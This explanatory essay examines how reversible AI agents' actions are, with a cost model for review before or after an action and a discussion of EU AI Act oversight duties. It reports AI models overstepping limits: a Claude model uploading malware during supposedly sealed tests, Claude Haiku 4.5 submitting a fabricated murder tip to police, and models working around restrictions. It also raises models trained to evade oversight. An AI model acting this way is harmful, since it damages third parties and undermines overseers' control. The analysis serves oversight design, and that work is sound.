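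An agent's payment can be undone only while somebody has the power to return the money. A card company can reverse a disputed payment, and an exchange can cancel some trades. A bank transfer is harder to get back once the recipient has withdrawn the money, and a cryptocurrency payment has no company in the middle that could reverse it. A mistaken $1,000 payment can therefore be almost fully recoverable or permanent, depending on how the agent paid.

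Physical harm cannot be undone and can at best be compensated for. In Anthropic's study of how customers use its agents, the riskiest groups of actions included moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, and showing patients' medical records to users. The groups in which agents acted most independently included trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic could not see whether an action had any effect outside the conversation, so some of these may have been simulations. If they were real, restoring a snapshot of the agent's own system would not reverse their effects.

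Other effects are reversible at first but become permanent when somebody acts on them. During security tests in 2026, a Claude model that was supposed to be cut off from the internet uploaded malware to it. According to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), 15 systems had downloaded and run the malware before it was removed. Removing the upload prevented further downloads but did not repair those 15 systems, whose owners would each have to learn about the malware and clean up after it.

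Undoing an agent's actions gets harder as more organisations are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings in which agents deal with each other. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. With each successive setting, the available controls are further out of an organisation's reach.

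How easily an agent's action can be undone depends partly on who controls the other agents that have responded to it. Suppose a retailer's agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, and within a minute the supplier's agent has bought timber and booked a lorry. If one company owns both agents, it can cancel everything and absorb the cost. If the two companies have a contract, the retailer can cancel only on the supplier's terms, and will probably have to pay for the timber. If the order went through an open marketplace, the supplier's agent may have passed parts of it on to sellers the retailer has never heard of. In all three cases, the retailer could delete the order from its database, but that would only remove its record of what it owes.

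### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was only a database entry, so it was about as easy to reverse as any effect can be. But reversing it required both knowledge that the tip was false and access to the record. Anthropic could find out that it was false and the police had access to the record, so any correction had to wait until Anthropic told them, more than a week after it discovered the tip.

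The police could still remove or label the tip, because the spam filter had caught it and no detective had acted on it. The department also told reporters that it treats tips as possible leads and vets them before relying on them. So at least two barriers stood between the form and an investigation, both on the police's side.

The police did not accept that this settled the matter. They said their safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of a system presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a killing. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they were also worried about automated tools adding to their backlog. Deleting one tip can't repair that kind of harm. If staff start to suspect that tips come from machines, they may take longer over real ones or filter them more harshly. *AI Agent Sends Fake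 Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also spent time meeting Anthropic.

If the tip had passed the filter, police could have acted on it during the 72 days before Anthropic discovered it. A detective might have asked a witness about the person the tip described. The witness, hearing that somebody else had seen such a person, might have started to remember one. Removing the tip from the file later would not restore the witness's earlier memory, and a defence lawyer would have good reason to question anything the witness said afterwards.

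Anthropic is changing how it trains its models. According to Fortune, it attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That description doesn't fit the tip very well, because no rule barred the model from submitting forms. It may better fit a separate case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. In tests like these, software could reliably prevent submissions by letting the model fill in a form and blocking the final click. The researchers would still find out whether the model can use the page. Anthropic has notified each of the government agencies involved in the cases it found, which is how it can still compensate for what the models did.

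### When to hold an action

A hold is clearly right for the police form because it has no downside. For most actions a hold does have a downside, and a simple calculation can help decide whether to use one. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Prior review catches a share *q* of the errors. Later review catches a share *q*′, and a share *ρ* of the loss from those errors is still recoverable.

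With prior review alone, the errors that get through cost *pL*(1 − *q*) per action on average. With later review alone, the average loss is *pL*(1 − *q*′*ρ*), because catching an error saves only the recoverable part. Prior review therefore reduces the expected loss by

*pL*(1 − *q*′*ρ*) − *pL*(1 − *q*) = *pL*(*q* − *q*′*ρ*),

and it pays if this is more than the extra cost of delay and false alarms.

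Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and an error costs $100,000, so *pL* is $100. Review before the action catches 80% of errors, while review afterward catches 90% because the reviewer has more time and can see what happened.

If 95% of the loss is recoverable, the formula gives 100 × (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.95) = −$5.50, so prior review is worse than later review even if prior review is free. If nothing is recoverable and everything else stays the same, the formula gives 100 × 0.8 = $80, so the company should be willing to pay up to $80 to have each action checked first.

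If a person earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each review, a review costs $5. If that person also wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, at $100 each in lost time, the cost rises to about $6 per action. Reviewing actions beforehand is then worthwhile if less than about 82% of the loss is recoverable. But if only one action in 20,000 is wrong, *pL* falls to $5, and a $6 review is not worthwhile even when the effect is permanent, though review by a model that costs a few cents per check still would be.

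These figures apply when a company chooses one kind of review or the other. If it already reviews actions afterwards, adding a check beforehand gains it *pLq*(1 − *q*′*ρ*), assuming each check catches its usual share of errors independently of the other. With *ρ* at 0.95 this is $11.60, so prior review does have some value for recoverable effects. The true value is probably lower, because the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first. If the later review caught only half of what the earlier one let through, the gain would be $4.

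The recoverable share also depends on how soon the later review happens. Railway, for example, allows deletions to be undone for 48 hours. If staff review deletions once a day, every error they find is still within that window, and *ρ* stays near 0.95. If they review once a week, only about two in seven of the errors they find are. The average recoverable share then falls to about 0.27, and prior review goes from a loss of $5.50 to a gain of about $56 per action. More frequent review might provide the same protection as a hold and cost less.

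### Where the calculation misleads

The error probability is usually a guess. An agent that has done a task 3,000 times without a mistake could still have an error rate of 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of such a record. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a mistake, under the same conditions the agent will meet later. In the example with no recovery, if *p* could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a review is worth between $8 and $800. The calculation is more useful for comparing actions than for putting a dollar value on reviewing any one of them.

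When a possible loss exceeds a company's assets, the company has too little financial reason to pay for review. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 million of irreversible damage. A prior review that catches 80% of errors is worth $4,000. But a company with assets of $5 million can't lose more than that, so the review is worth only $400 to the company. If the review costs $1,000, the company saves money by skipping it, and other people carry most of the risk. Averages are also a poor guide when the loss is a death or the end of the company, because savings on other actions don't make up for it. It would be sensible to set a ceiling on the worst plausible outcome and hold any action that exceeds it, whatever the estimate of *p*.

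Some harms come from several actions that each look harmless. An agent that answers questions about a company's staff might be allowed to give totals but not details about individuals. A manager asks how many people in the sales team took sick leave last month, and the agent answers 12. The manager then asks for the total without Maria, and the agent answers 11. Together, the two answers disclose that Maria took sick leave. A reviewer who considers one action at a time would set *L* at about zero for both and approve them. Catching this requires checking the sequence of actions, for example by refusing to give a total for a group that differs by one person from a group already counted.

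### How many actions are irreversible

The rule would be of little use if most actions had to wait. Anthropic's data suggests that few would, because Claude judged only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls to be irreversible. A tool call is one use of a tool by a model, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude, rather than staff, judged each call from the surrounding text because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the data.

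That method has trouble identifying which actions can be undone. The text of a command to delete a database is the same whether or not the owner has a backup somewhere else, so the model's answer is a guess. Anthropic also could not always tell a real action from a test, and some customers may have had people reviewing actions at a later stage that Anthropic could not see. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

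The share is also an average over calls, and many of those calls come from long coding jobs with many file edits. A customer-service job might consist of five calls, the last of which sends an email. Irreversible effects could be much more common when counted by job. If every call had the same 0.8% chance of an irreversible effect, 55% of jobs with 100 calls would include at least one. But irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the figure should be lower for a typical coding job and higher for customer service.

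Holding only irreversible actions requires a way to recognise them. Anthropic did not test whether agents know when they are about to do something irreversible. Its closest evidence is on when Claude Code stops on its own. About 11% of those stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Simple tasks can also involve irreversible actions, and the agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job.

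Even an agent that is good at detecting irreversible actions would hold many actions unnecessarily. In 10,000 actions, about 80 would be irreversible at Anthropic's rate. If the agent recognised 90% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would hold 72 irreversible actions, miss 8 and hold 198 that could have been undone. Nearly three quarters of the holds would be unnecessary, and reviewers might start approving held actions by habit.

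Labels from toolmakers could reduce the guessing. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as "destructive" if it may delete or overwrite something. Under the standard, software should not rely on these labels unless they come from a trusted source. A hold also depends on whether an action can be undone, which is slightly different from whether it is destructive. Sending an email does not count as destructive because it only adds something, but nobody can unsend it. Overwriting a file does count, even though version control can reverse it in seconds.

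### The EU's oversight duty and the stop button

European law already contains a duty that bears on these choices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to

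- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

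The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Many agents will not be covered even then. The Act does not define "agent" (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*), and its duties depend on what a system is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes and deploys code generally is not. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds is generally not high-risk either, unless it plays a part in decisions such as who gets credit or insurance. Article 14 therefore probably would not have applied to the agent at PocketOS. These categories have little to do with whether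 an agent's effects can be undone.

People who build and study agents disagree about whether the ability to stop one is enough. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because it expects such laws to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Its evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupt it more often. Experienced users interrupt in around 9% of turns and new users in 5%, where a turn is the work Claude does between the user's message and when it stops.

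This evidence describes users' habits more than safety, and it doesn't measure how often a user stopped something harmful in time. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly can miss an entire turn. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. Its argument against requiring approval for every action is still good, because people readily click through prompts.

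Nannini and colleagues put more weight on what happens before anyone presses stop. They argue that a standard for applying Article 14 would have to address the gap in oversight left when an agent carries out many steps without approval. They want limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the model, and think a provider should begin by listing everything its agent can do to the outside world. They also raise the possibility that training could teach a model to evade oversight, in which case people might not press the stop button because nothing looked wrong. Their firmest conclusion is that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

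The wording of Article 14 favours the broader view. It lists the stop button alongside other measures, including reversing the output, and requires the oversight as a whole to be effective. A stop button doesn't make oversight effective if the agent does the damage in 9 seconds and the person needs 10 to react. It also can't recall a sent message, and if the agent has passed work to other companies' agents, those agents keep running after it stops. But the Act doesn't require approval of every action. A provider could reasonably satisfy both sides by holding only irreversible actions for approval and keeping the means to reverse the rest.

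Providers have had little official help deciding whether that would be enough. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. The draft European standard on human oversight had not gone out for public comment, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year.
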